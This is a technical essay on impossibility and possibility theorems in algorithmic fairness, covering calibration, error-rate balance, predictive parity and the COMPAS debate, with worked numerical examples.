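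A claim that a guarantee fails needs only one bad case. A bad case from a narrow class is also a bad case in any wider class, so narrowing the class makes the claim stronger. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) uses this logic for methods that learn a yes/no rule from a finite sample. It assumes that the data contain no noise and that a perfectly accurate rule exists. Than divides the error rate outside a chosen subgroup by the error rate inside it, or by a small constant c if the rate inside is lower than c. For every learning method, the expected value of this ratio is at least 1/4 on the worst noise-free population. Noise-free populations are a special case, so the bound also holds when the class includes noisy ones.

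Than concludes that even clean data do not prevent unequal performance. The bound alone does not show this, because a method with equal error rates in both groups has a ratio of 1, which is above the minimum of 1/4. The bound does imply that no method can guarantee a very low error rate outside the subgroup. The divisor is never below c, so the expected error rate there is at least c/4 in the worst case.

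### Implying more and closing off a reply

One theorem is logically stronger than another if it implies the other. A theorem can also be stronger in a debate if it rules out a reply that an opponent would otherwise make. The obvious reply to negative results about fairness is "collect better data".

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is stronger because it assumes that the risks are known. The impossibility then also holds when the risks are unknown, and an institution cannot reply that it only needs better estimates of them. It can still reply that it will look for features that bring it closer to perfect prediction, or that it will measure a different outcome, since the theorem takes the recorded outcome as given.

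A negative result can also rule out an objection without implying anything about poorer data. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) assume that each task has its own similarity metric. They prove that classifiers which are individually fair on their own can form an unfair system when they compete, as when two advertisers bid to show an ad to the same person. A bad metric therefore cannot explain this failure. But the theorem does not cover an institution with the wrong metric, whose classifiers may be unfair before they are combined.

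Wang and colleagues estimate how accurate any classifier could be under given group fairness constraints, assuming perfect knowledge of the data distribution and unlimited computing power. On standard datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data, the best existing methods came close to this limit, so a better algorithm would not help much there. Collecting better data could still help, because the limit is specific to a particular set of features. When some groups had more missing values than others, the fairness methods became much less effective. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting data in such a case, but not when the type of model fits one group badly, since more data would not fix that.

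A generous assumption weakens a positive result, because a guarantee that depends on good data doesn't cover an institution with poor data. Dwork and Ilvento also give a fair way to combine classifiers, which is to pick one task at random and run its classifier. The combined system is fair if each classifier is fair under the correct metric for its task. This assumption about metrics limits how widely their positive result can be used, even though it makes their negative result more convincing.

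Hardt and colleagues needed a second theorem for the same reason. They show how to turn a score into decisions with equal error rates, and prove that the result is the best possible if the score is the best prediction the features allow. Real scores are worse, so the second theorem bounds the additional loss by 2√2 times a measure of the distance between the actual score and the ideal one. An impossibility proved for ideal scores needs no such theorem, provided that the two premises hold.

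### Four kinds of negative result

The effect of a generous assumption depends on the kind of negative result it supports. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that certain fairness criteria conflict for every procedure and every population outside the exceptional cases. Giving the procedure more information strengthens such a result until the information lets the procedure satisfy all the criteria at once. Excluding populations weakens the result unless a reduction extends it to them.

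Other theorems, like the one about competing advertisers, show that a guarantee fails. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee equal error rates for every task, even if its designer knows how the features are distributed in the population. Such a theorem is stronger when it assumes better information or a narrower class of cases, as long as at least one bad case remains.

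A negative result may also show that some fact cannot be determined from the data. Hardt and colleagues describe two lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial activity with their group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. An oblivious test, which uses only those three quantities, cannot tell the scenarios apart even with unlimited data. Access to the features does not help much either, because both causal explanations fit the same figures. Assuming exact statistics therefore strengthens the result, but the result would no longer hold if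 the lender were assumed to know which features cause repayment.

The theorems in *Abstracting Fairness* belong to a fourth kind, which shows that one task is at least as hard as another, at least if computing time is unlimited. *Abstracting Fairness* shows that a procedure can extract a rough similarity metric from anyone who can tell fair classifiers from unfair ones. This is a negative result only for those who hoped to rely on such a judge instead of finding a metric. For them, the assumption of a sufficient representation rules out the reply that a judge could manage without a metric if the data were better. For someone who wants a metric, the theorem is a positive result, and the assumption limits its use. If the records are too poor to express any truly fair classifier, a perfect judge will reject every candidate and there is nothing to extract. The assumption adds nothing to what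 the basic theorem implies, because that theorem already covers any consistent judge, including one who accepts some unfair classifiers or none at all.

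## Calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe's defenders wanted a score to mean the same thing in both groups, and ProPublica wanted the groups to have equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a single score can rarely meet both demands. It can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

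### Two lines that meet at one point

In a group of N people, μ of whom have the outcome, calibrated scores add up to μ. Calibration means that 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The same holds at every other score.

Now split this total by outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The N − μ people without the outcome contribute (N − μ)x and the others contribute μy, so

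(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

For each group, this equation describes a straight line in x and y. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. Both lines pass through (0, 1), and each line's slope, −(N − μ)/μ, depends only on the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at (0, 1), where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide, and any point on that line satisfies both equations.

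For the 120 people, the equations are 30x + 30y = 30 in group 1 and 42x + 18y = 18 in group 2. Scoring everyone at their true risk gives averages of (0.32, 0.68) in group 1 and (0.229, 0.467) in group 2, and each pair satisfies its group's equation. Scoring everyone at their group's base rate gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3), which are on the same two lines. The court can change the averages by changing the score, but they must stay on these lines if the score is calibrated.

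With these records, a calibrated score cannot satisfy either of the two balance conditions. The true-risk scores are the most informative available, and blurring them only moves each group towards its base-rate point. The average score for people without the outcome is therefore at least 0.32 in group 1 and at most 0.3 in group 2. For people with the outcome, it is at least 0.5 in group 1 and at most 0.467 in group 2. More informative records can allow a score to be calibrated and satisfy one balance condition, which might be enough when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open the question of when a score can do both.

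They also apply the theorem to medicine. Suppose that more women than men carry some disease, and that a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. This follows from the arithmetic of risk estimates, whatever the disease.

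### When base rates are equal

When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but the only score guaranteed to do so gives everyone the common base rate and so can't distinguish between people. The most accurate score, which gives everyone their true risk, may still be unbalanced. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 0.8 and half has a risk of 0.2, while the other group is split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1. Both base rates are 0.5, but the average score among people with the outcome is 0.68 in the first group and 0.82 in the second.

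A court could restore balance by giving a random 44% of the second group a score of 0.5. The scores would still be calibrated but less accurate for that group. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a fair score better than the useless one exists exactly when one informative calibrated score favours the first group and another favours the second, or when a single such score treats them equally. If everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether such a fair score exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. They leave open how hard the problem is when scores can be assigned at random.

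### What the theorem grants and what it leaves out

The theorem holds even when the risks are known, and it applies to any method of scoring, human or machine, including lotteries that give different scores to people with the same features. It also covers yes/no classification, which is the case with only two scores, each equal to the share of people in that class who have the outcome.

The proof involves only scores, outcomes and groups, so it holds no matter what information the procedure had about individuals. Smola and Smola observe that it therefore establishes slightly more than the theorem states, namely that the score itself must be perfect. They also show that the proof does not require full calibration. The average score need only differ from the base rate by the same amount in both groups, because subtracting one group's equation from the other's then gives y − x = 1. Since scores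 lie between 0 and 1, y = 1 and x = 0.

The theorem also assumes nothing about how the data arose. The outcomes may reflect people's behaviour, biased policing or both, and the criteria conflict in the same way as long as the recorded base rates differ. The features may even consist only of an existing risk tool's output. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model closely matches the situation in which someone wants to adjust the scores of a well-calibrated tool. Outside the exceptional cases, no such adjustment can satisfy all three conditions.

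### How much tolerance helps

A court might accept scores that satisfy the conditions only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a second theorem for the case where each equality has to hold only to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function f(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does, but the theorem's statement doesn't include the rate. A court could not tell from the statement alone whether a tolerance of 5% would remove the conflict or barely reduce it.

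The proof supplies a formula, f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). A tolerance of 1% gives 0.105 and a tolerance of 5% gives 0.32. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, the base rates were 0.12 apart. At 1%, the base rates are too far apart to count as approximately equal, so the theorem still requires nearly perfect prediction. At 5%, they count as approximately equal, so the theorem no longer rules out a suitable score, though it doesn't show that one exists.

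Smola and Smola give a sharper bound, proportional to the tolerance. Suppose a score is calibrated and its average within each outcome class differs by at most a tolerance τ between the groups. Its average error, meaning the average distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0), is then at most τ divided by the difference in base rates. With base rates 0.12 apart, τ = 0.01 requires an average error of at most 0.083, which is close to perfect prediction. With τ = 0.05 the limit is 0.42, compared with an error of about 0.5 from giving everyone their group's base rate. When base rates are fairly close, a small tolerance therefore makes a large difference to the accuracy required. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* turns this link between accuracy and the size of the conflict into an exact equation.

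### Chouldechova's identity

Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which concerns decisions rather than scores. Chouldechova uses one equation to show why predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value, the share of its flagged members who have the outcome.

In a group of N people, the rule correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) and wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Putting these together and solving for the false positive rate gives

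FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The table applies the identity to the 120 people, with everyone at 0.8 flagged, and to ProPublica's counts. In each row, the last number is the product of the other three, apart from rounding.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
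| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

If the positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in both groups but the prevalence is not, the false positive rates must differ. Equalizing the error rates instead makes the predictive values differ. If COMPAS's error rates for white defendants had matched those for black defendants, 51% of white defendants rated higher risk would have been arrested again, compared with 63% of black defendants with that rating.

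Chouldechova finds that COMPAS roughly satisfies predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but that its error rates are unequal at every cutoff.

The inequality affects sentences if judges punish high-risk defendants more severely. Chouldechova considers a policy with one penalty for defendants labeled high-risk and a lighter one for everyone else. Under this policy, she shows, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in how often the tool labels members of each group high-risk. If a high-risk label added ten months, black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than white defendants with none.

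The identity allows exceptions that the theorem about scores does not. If a rule makes no false positives, the equation holds with PPV = 1 and FPR = 0 whatever the base rate. Suppose again that the court records missed hearings, and that everyone with both the riskier record and a missed hearing has the outcome, 15 people in group 1 and 5 in group 2. The court flags all 5 in group 2 and, by lottery, five-ninths of the 15 in group 1. Every flag is correct, and the false negative rate is 72% in both groups. This rule has equal error rates and predictive parity even though it is far from perfect. It doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because the unflagged people have the outcome at different rates, 42% in group 1 and 24% in group 2.

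Calibration and predictive parity are also easy to confuse. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova claimed that a calibrated score gives equal predictive values at any cutoff, which would mean that calibration leads to unequal error rates. The 2017 version corrects this. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that have predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in predictive value is at most twice the largest calibration error. Chouldechova's identity still applies to these decisions, so they generally have unequal error rates.

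Here too, the conflict eases if the measures only have to be nearly equal. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested five real-world datasets and found many models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all nearly equal across groups, even with moderately different base rates. One possible reason, given the identity, is that the gap in predictive values shrinks as flags become more reliable. With the base rates from Broward County, equal error rates could produce predictive values of 63% and 51%, as above, but also 90% and 85%.

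### Demographic parity

Applied to scores, demographic parity requires each group to have the same average score. This conflicts with calibration, under which a group's average score equals its base rate. In the example, calibration requires averages of 0.5 and 0.3.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions together. If x and y, the average scores of the two outcome classes, are the same in both groups, the overall average score is 0.5x + 0.5y in group 1 and 0.7x + 0.3y in group 2. These are equal only if x = y, meaning that people with the outcome score no higher on average than people without it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the criteria are inconsistent whenever base rates differ, but this overlooks the case x = y. For example, a score of 0.4 for everyone satisfies all three conditions. The exception has little practical value because such a score can't tell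 people apart.

For yes/no decisions, Smola and Smola calculate how much accuracy is lost. Suppose a rule has equal error rates and flags the two groups at rates that differ by Δ. Its overall error rate is then at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − Δ/|p₁ − p₂|),

where p is the base rate of the whole population and p₁ and p₂ are those of the groups. For the 120 people, p is 0.4 and the group base rates differ by 0.2. A rule that flags the groups at rates 0.1 apart must be wrong about at least 20% of people. With no difference at all, the minimum is 40%, which is no better than flagging nobody.

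### A calibrated score with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The theorems were therefore overstated when they were presented to the public as proof that unequal errors were unavoidable. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the bias in the COMPAS formula "arises inevitably from the test's design".

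Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only of the decision made by applying one cutoff to everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues require balance, which constrains the average scores on each side of the cutoff as well as the number of people there. Chouldechova requires predictive parity of the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar drop balance and replace predictive parity with calibration of the score behind the decision, so both earlier theorems remain true.

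The 120 people can illustrate the method. The court first selects people by lottery. In group 1 it selects half of those at 0.8 and nobody at 0.2, and in group 2 it selects 82% of those at 0.8 and 6.4% of those at 0.2. Everyone then gets a new score, which is the share of people with the outcome among those in their group who had the same result in the lottery. The expected numbers are these:

| | Score if selected | Score if not selected | False positive rate | False negative rate |
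|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 18 of 45 (0.40) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Group 2 | 7.2 of 11.4 (0.63) | 10.8 of 48.6 (0.22) | 4.2 of 42 (10%) | 10.8 of 18 (60%) |

The new scores are calibrated within groups, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates. Balance still fails, because people with the outcome have an average score of 0.56 in group 1 and 0.39 in group 2. Predictive parity also fails, because 80% of the people flagged in group 1 have the outcome, compared with 63% in group 2. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal. For COMPAS, their method would preserve the calibration that Flores and colleagues defended but not the predictive parity that Northpointe defended.

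The method works only if the records are informative enough for the chosen cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a decision can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when, in each group, at least a share c of the flagged people have the outcome and less than a share c of the others do. The condition is necessary because scores at or above c average at least c, and calibration makes that average equal to the share with the outcome. It is sufficient because the court can use those shares as the scores, as in the table. The method also requires that some decision meeting this condition have error rates that are achievable in both groups. If the records contained only each person's group, calibrated scores would have to equal the base rates, and a cutoff of 0.4 would flag everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

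*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post with another worked example, questions whether exact agreement is likely in practice, since the curves showing which error rates each group's score can achieve would have to cross at the right point. Lotteries remove this obstacle by also making less accurate combinations of error rates achievable, including some that both groups can share.

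Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on the Broward County data with a cutoff of 0.54, which is appropriate if a wrongful flag is 1.17 times as bad as a missed reoffender. It removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used survey data to simulate a lender who wants people able to pay their bills to have the same chance of a loan whatever their education. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 79.5% of such people in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated one. Using their method, the lender approved 72.7% in both groups, and its loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532 on the scale they use. Leaving sensitive features out of the data was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

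Equalizing error rates can increase the total number of mistakes. Flagging everyone at 0.8 makes 24 mistakes among the 120 people, while the lottery makes 36 and even the best rule with equal error rates makes about 33. The shared cutoff is also less neutral than it looks, because the scores depend on the group. A person with a true risk of 0.2 may score above the cutoff in group 2 but never in group 1. A judge who saw only the score and the group would have no reason to treat the groups differently, but one who could also read the files would know that some of the people above the cutoff were low-risk.

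### The Pokémon Theorem

The results so far concern particular combinations of criteria. Smola and Smola ask whether any list of criteria could establish that a procedure is fair. They prove that no finite list can, a result called the Pokémon Theorem after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all". If the features are distributed differently in the two groups, a procedure that meets every criterion on the list still fails some other criterion.

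The theorem covers criteria that require some function of the features to have the same average in both groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the rule flags and 0 for everyone else. Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector δ in an infinite-dimensional space. The vector is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and it holds when δ is at right angles to it. If a nonzero δ is at right angles to every direction on the list, the direction of δ itself gives a new criterion, which fails.

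If the features can take infinitely many values, then for any finite list of tests there are also groups that pass every test and still differ. If the features can take only finitely many values, a finite list can be enough. The records of the 120 people come in only two kinds, so checking whether the riskier kind is equally common in both groups would show whether the groups' records are distributed alike. A finite list can also be enough for a limited class of questions. If only the averages of ten features matter, ten comparisons cover those averages and every weighted sum of them.

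Unlike the classical theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. But it treats any difference between the groups' data as a potential failure of fairness, and Smola and Smola concede that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. A lender might reasonably ignore the criterion that fails. Long lists of criteria may also be unnecessary. In their experiments, the best two criteria left only about 10% of the measured difference between the groups in the COMPAS data, though an income dataset from California needed 30 criteria.

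The classical conflicts return when the list is long enough to guarantee a property of the score. Equal selection rates at every cutoff guarantee that the score has the same distribution in both groups. Equal error rates at every cutoff guarantee that it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. A third infinite list guarantees calibration in Chouldechova's sense. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, a score with equal selection rates and equal error rates at every cutoff carries no information about the outcome. Only perfect prediction has both equal error rates at every cutoff and calibration, and no score has both equal selection rates at every cutoff and calibration.

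The connection between the Pokémon Theorem and the classical impossibilities is looser than Smola and Smola suggest when they conclude that the theorem is the source. Their proof that calibration conflicts with equal error rates uses the same averages as the two-line argument, not the missing criterion. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also doesn't require an infinite list of error-rate comparisons, because calibration and two equal averages are enough to force the score to be perfect. Smola and Smola's bound for finite lists is much weaker. If a calibrated score meets the best m error-rate criteria for each outcome, its average error is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × |p₁ − p₂|). With base rates 0.2 apart, as in the example, this limit is at least 1, and so excludes nothing, until m reaches 25.

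## How better information shrinks the conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Most institutions meet neither condition, because their records help predict people's outcomes but not with certainty. For them, the practical questions are how large the conflict is and how much of it better records would remove.

### Between ignorance and perfect prediction

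Suppose a court knows only a group's base rate μ and gives every member that score. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between people's scores and their outcomes (1 or 0), is then μ(1 − μ). A better score removes a share ρ of this error, where ρ is 0 for the base-rate score and 1 for perfect prediction. Statisticians call ρ the share of variance explained, because for a calibrated score it equals the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the outcomes.

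Together, μ and ρ fix the two averages that balance compares. Let m₀ be the average score of people without the outcome and m₁ the average score of people with it. If we multiply each person's score by their outcome, the average over the group is μm₁, since only people with the outcome contribute. Calibration makes this equal to the average squared score, because a share s of the people who score s have the outcome. The average squared score is μ² plus the variance of the scores, or μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing by μ gives m₁, and m₀ follows because calibrated scores average μ:

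m₀ = μ(1 − ρ)

m₁ = 1 − (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and the same ρ in both groups, the gap between the groups is 0.2(1 − ρ), both for people without the outcome and for people with it.

| ρ | m₀ in groups 1 and 2 | m₁ in groups 1 and 2 | Each gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.225 | 0.625 and 0.475 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.10 |
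| 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

So the conflict does not stay at full strength until prediction becomes perfect. It shrinks in a straight line as the score explains more.

Real scores rarely explain the same share of the variance in outcomes in both groups. For the 120 people scored at their true risk, this share, ρ, is 0.36 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2. Because of this difference, the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.09 among people without the outcome but 0.21 among people with it.

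A court could use such differences to close one of the gaps. If ρ starts at 0.5 in both groups, raising it to 0.7 in group 1 lowers m₀ there from 0.25 to 0.15, which closes the gap for people without the outcome. But it also raises m₁ in group 1 from 0.75 to 0.85, which doubles the gap for people with the outcome to 0.20. Making group 2's score less informative instead is worse, because ρ there would have to fall to 0.17 and the gap for people with the outcome would grow to 0.33.

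### The unfairness budget

These formulas assume calibration within each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* requires only that the score be calibrated for the population as a whole, and so covers scores that violate all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions at once. For a yes/no outcome, it proves that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (g₁ − g₀),

where g₁ is group 1's share of the people with the outcome and g₀ is its share of the people without it. The right-hand side is the unfairness budget. Imbalance is the gap in average scores at each outcome, and miscalibration is the gap in outcome rates at each score. Each gap carries a weight, which is the share of the population at that outcome or score multiplied by the two groups' shares of the people there. Gaps where one group is nearly absent therefore count for little.

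The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we sort people into categories, the covariance of two quantities equals their average covariance within the categories plus the covariance of their category averages. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable that is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2.

Sorting people by score gives Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G). The last term contains Z because, under overall calibration, the average outcome at each score is the score itself. Sorting people by outcome splits Cov(Z, G) in turn into imbalance and the covariance between the average score and group 1's share at each outcome. The average score rises by m₁ − m₀ between the two outcomes, and this difference is ρ (now for the whole population), so the covariance is ρ × Cov(Y, G). Putting the steps together,

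miscalibration + imbalance = (1 − ρ) × Cov(Y, G).

This is the same budget in another form, because Cov(Y, G) equals the variance of the outcomes times g₁ − g₀, and 1 − ρ is the share of that variance left as error.

For the 120 people, group 1 has 30 of the 48 people with the outcome and 30 of the 72 without it, so g₁ − g₀ is 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.208. The true-risk score has a mean squared error of 0.16, and the budget is 0.0333. On the other side, miscalibration is zero, the gap of 0.213 for people with the outcome has a weight of 0.094, and the gap of 0.091 for people without it has a weight of 0.146. These contribute 0.0200 and 0.0133, which add up to the budget. The same calculation for other scores gives:

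| Score | Mean squared error | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance, no outcome | Imbalance, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.240 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 |
| Group's base rate | 0.230 | 0.0479 | 0 | 0.0292 | 0.0188 |
| True risk | 0.160 | 0.0333 | 0 | 0.0133 | 0.0200 |
| Risk once the court records missed hearings | 0.147 | 0.0306 | 0 | 0.0089 | 0.0217 |

The last row shows that one part can grow even when the total shrinks. Recording missed hearings identifies 15 people in group 1 who are certain to reoffend but only 5 in group 2, so the gap for people with the outcome widens from 0.213 to 0.231.

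Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the total, so the total can fall even as individual gaps grow. If the court could predict group 1 perfectly but knew only the base rate of group 2, the budget would fall to 0.0219, a third less than with the true-risk score. But people with the outcome would score 0.7 higher on average in group 1 than in group 2, and people without it would score 0.3 lower. These gaps would contribute 0.0656 and −0.0438 to the total, each larger in magnitude than anything in the table except the miscalibration of the uniform score. *An Accounting Identity* acknowledges that such offsets may not be ethically acceptable, and suggests that a regulator could limit the largest single gap instead. Its conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements is correct for the net total, but a person affected by one of the gaps may not benefit.

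The identity also applies to yes/no ratings, where the budget splits into gaps in predictive values and gaps in error rates. ProPublica's counts of black and white defendants in Broward County give a budget of 0.0263, with 0.0147 from unequal error rates and 0.0116 from unequal predictive values. The predictive-value part comes mostly from the difference in re-arrest rates among defendants rated low risk. With no information, the budget would have been 0.0289. Dividing defendants into "low" and "higher" risk explains only 9% of the variance in new arrests, so it removes only 9% of the conflict.

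The paper's experiments tested four kinds of model on four standard datasets (COMPAS, census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls), using anywhere from one feature to all of them. The measured total followed the identity closely in every dataset. The experiments also tested nine ready-made fairness methods from two software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other, and most also lost accuracy, which enlarged the budget. On the COMPAS data, penalizing imbalance among people who reoffended shifted the imbalance among those who did not so far that it reversed direction.

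All these errors are measured against the recorded outcome, so a lower figure does nothing for people whose outcomes the police recorded wrongly.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, rather than a yes or no. *An Accounting Identity* gives an example in which incomes, scaled from 0 to 1, are spread evenly, and the record shows only whether a person is in the upper or lower half. The score is 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half the two groups' incomes are distributed alike. The groups have average incomes of 0.7 and 0.3, and the score is far from perfect. Yet it is calibrated within groups, because at each score both groups have the same average income. It is also balanced, because people with the same income always get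 the same score.

With many outcome values, the budget is a covariance between group 1's share and the average prediction error at each income. In this example, the predictions in each half are too high at some incomes and too low at others, so the errors cancel. The conflict returns if group 1's share only rises or only falls with income and the average score never changes faster than income. The example violates the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

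The conflict can return if somebody then makes a yes/no decision. A lender who cares only whether income exceeds 0.7 is again predicting a yes/no outcome, with a risk of 0.6 in the upper half and 0 in the lower. Among people whose income is below 0.7, the average risk score is 0.47 in group 1 and 0.03 in group 2.

### Withholding information to close one gap

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) keep calibration within groups and give up one of the two balance conditions. They start with the best available calibrated score for each group. In the group with the lower error of the kind they want to equalize, they replace the scores of a randomly chosen fraction α of people with the group's base rate. The group's scores stay calibrated, its ρ falls to (1 − α)ρ, and its error rises to match the other group's.

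The original records on the 120 people contain too little information for this to work, but it becomes possible once the court also records missed hearings. People without the outcome then score 0.28 on average in group 1 and 0.22 in group 2. Giving a random 75% of group 2 a score of 0.3 raises the 0.22 to 0.28, which closes that gap. It also lowers the average score of group 2's members with the outcome from 0.49 to 0.35, so the gap between the groups among people with the outcome grows from 0.23 to 0.37. The budget rises from 0.0306 to 0.0350.

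Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated scores can close the chosen gap with lower error than this method, as long as the original scores cannot be improved. They find the result unsettling because the method achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and because chance decides which members of that group lose their informative scores. They expect most practitioners to object to this in sensitive settings. They also prove that equalising a second, different combination of the two errors as well would require perfect prediction.

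The experiments by Pleiss and colleagues had mixed results. On census incomes, their method gave men and women with high incomes equally good scores but widened the gap for people with low incomes. On heart disease data from 906 adults, where they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, middle-aged and older patients started out nearly equal, so little had to change. The method failed on COMPAS because matching the average score of black defendants who did not reoffend would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than uninformative. Pleiss and colleagues recommend improving the predictions for black defendants instead, with more data or better features. Reich and Vijaykumar's method worked on COMPAS because it equalises decisions rather than average scores.

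### Adding information instead

Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, study the opposite strategy. They call a new calibrated score a refinement of an old one if, for every v, the people whose old score was v have new scores that average v. Recording missed hearings produces a refinement because it splits the people who scored 0.8 equally between 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8.

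Suppose a lender or a court selects a fixed share of each group, starting with the highest scores. Garg and colleagues prove that a refinement within each group never lowers the predictive value or the share of people with the outcome who are selected, and never raises the false positive rate. If the court can detain 15 people in group 1 and 5 in group 2, with the original records it must choose at random among people scored 0.8, and about 4 of the 20 it detains would not have reoffended. If the records also include missed hearings, all 20 people it detains would have reoffended.

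At these fixed rates, the gap between the groups can still widen. The share of reoffenders detained rises from 40% to 50% in group 1 and from 22% to 28% in group 2. The main theorem of Garg and colleagues therefore concerns the best rule for a stated goal. After a refinement, a lender can keep the old selection rates or error rates in each group and do at least as well on profit and on the benefit to borrowers, so the smallest disparity compatible with a given profit never increases. A lender who maximises only profit might still choose a rule that benefits one group less than before, so the goal has to include that benefit if it is to be protected.

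More information in total is not enough. Garg and colleagues compare two calibrated scores for a population with a base rate of one half. The first gives 60% of people a score of 1/3 and the rest 3/4. The second gives a quarter of people 0 and the rest 2/3. The second explains twice as much of the variance (ρ is 1/3 rather than 1/6), but a lender who needs a 70% chance of repayment can lend to 40% of people with the first score and to nobody with the second. The extra information is about people who would not have got a loan under either score. A new score can also refine the old one for the population as a whole while losing all the old score's information about one group, which is why the theorem requires refinement within each group.

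Unequal information can look like a difference between people. In an extreme case, a score predicts group A perfectly and gives everyone in group B 0.5. The score is calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.7 selects every qualified member of A and no one in B, where half are qualified. Group B may really be less predictable, or the records may have lost more information about its members, and Garg and colleagues concede that it can be impossible to find out which. They offer a way to recover some lost information when two calibrated scores exist. The method puts people with the same pair of scores into one set and gives each set a new score, the share of its members who have the outcome, which refines both original scores.

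### Small differences and large ratios

An institution may not need exact equality between groups. Bell and Bynum argue that practitioners often accept a difference of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points, and they map which combinations of error rates satisfy several fairness criteria at once within such a tolerance.

Bell and Bynum's clearest case concerns false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If two groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, their accuracies differ by the difference in base rates times the difference between the two error rates. When the base rates are 20 points apart and accuracy may differ by up to 5 points, the two error rates can be up to 25 points apart, a condition met by 44% of all possible pairs of error rates. When the base rates are 10 points apart, 75% of pairs qualify. Exact equality is also possible, because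 a rule with a 20% error rate of each kind is 80% accurate in both groups, whatever their base rates. The strict impossibility that Bell and Bynum set out to relax therefore does not hold for these three measures.

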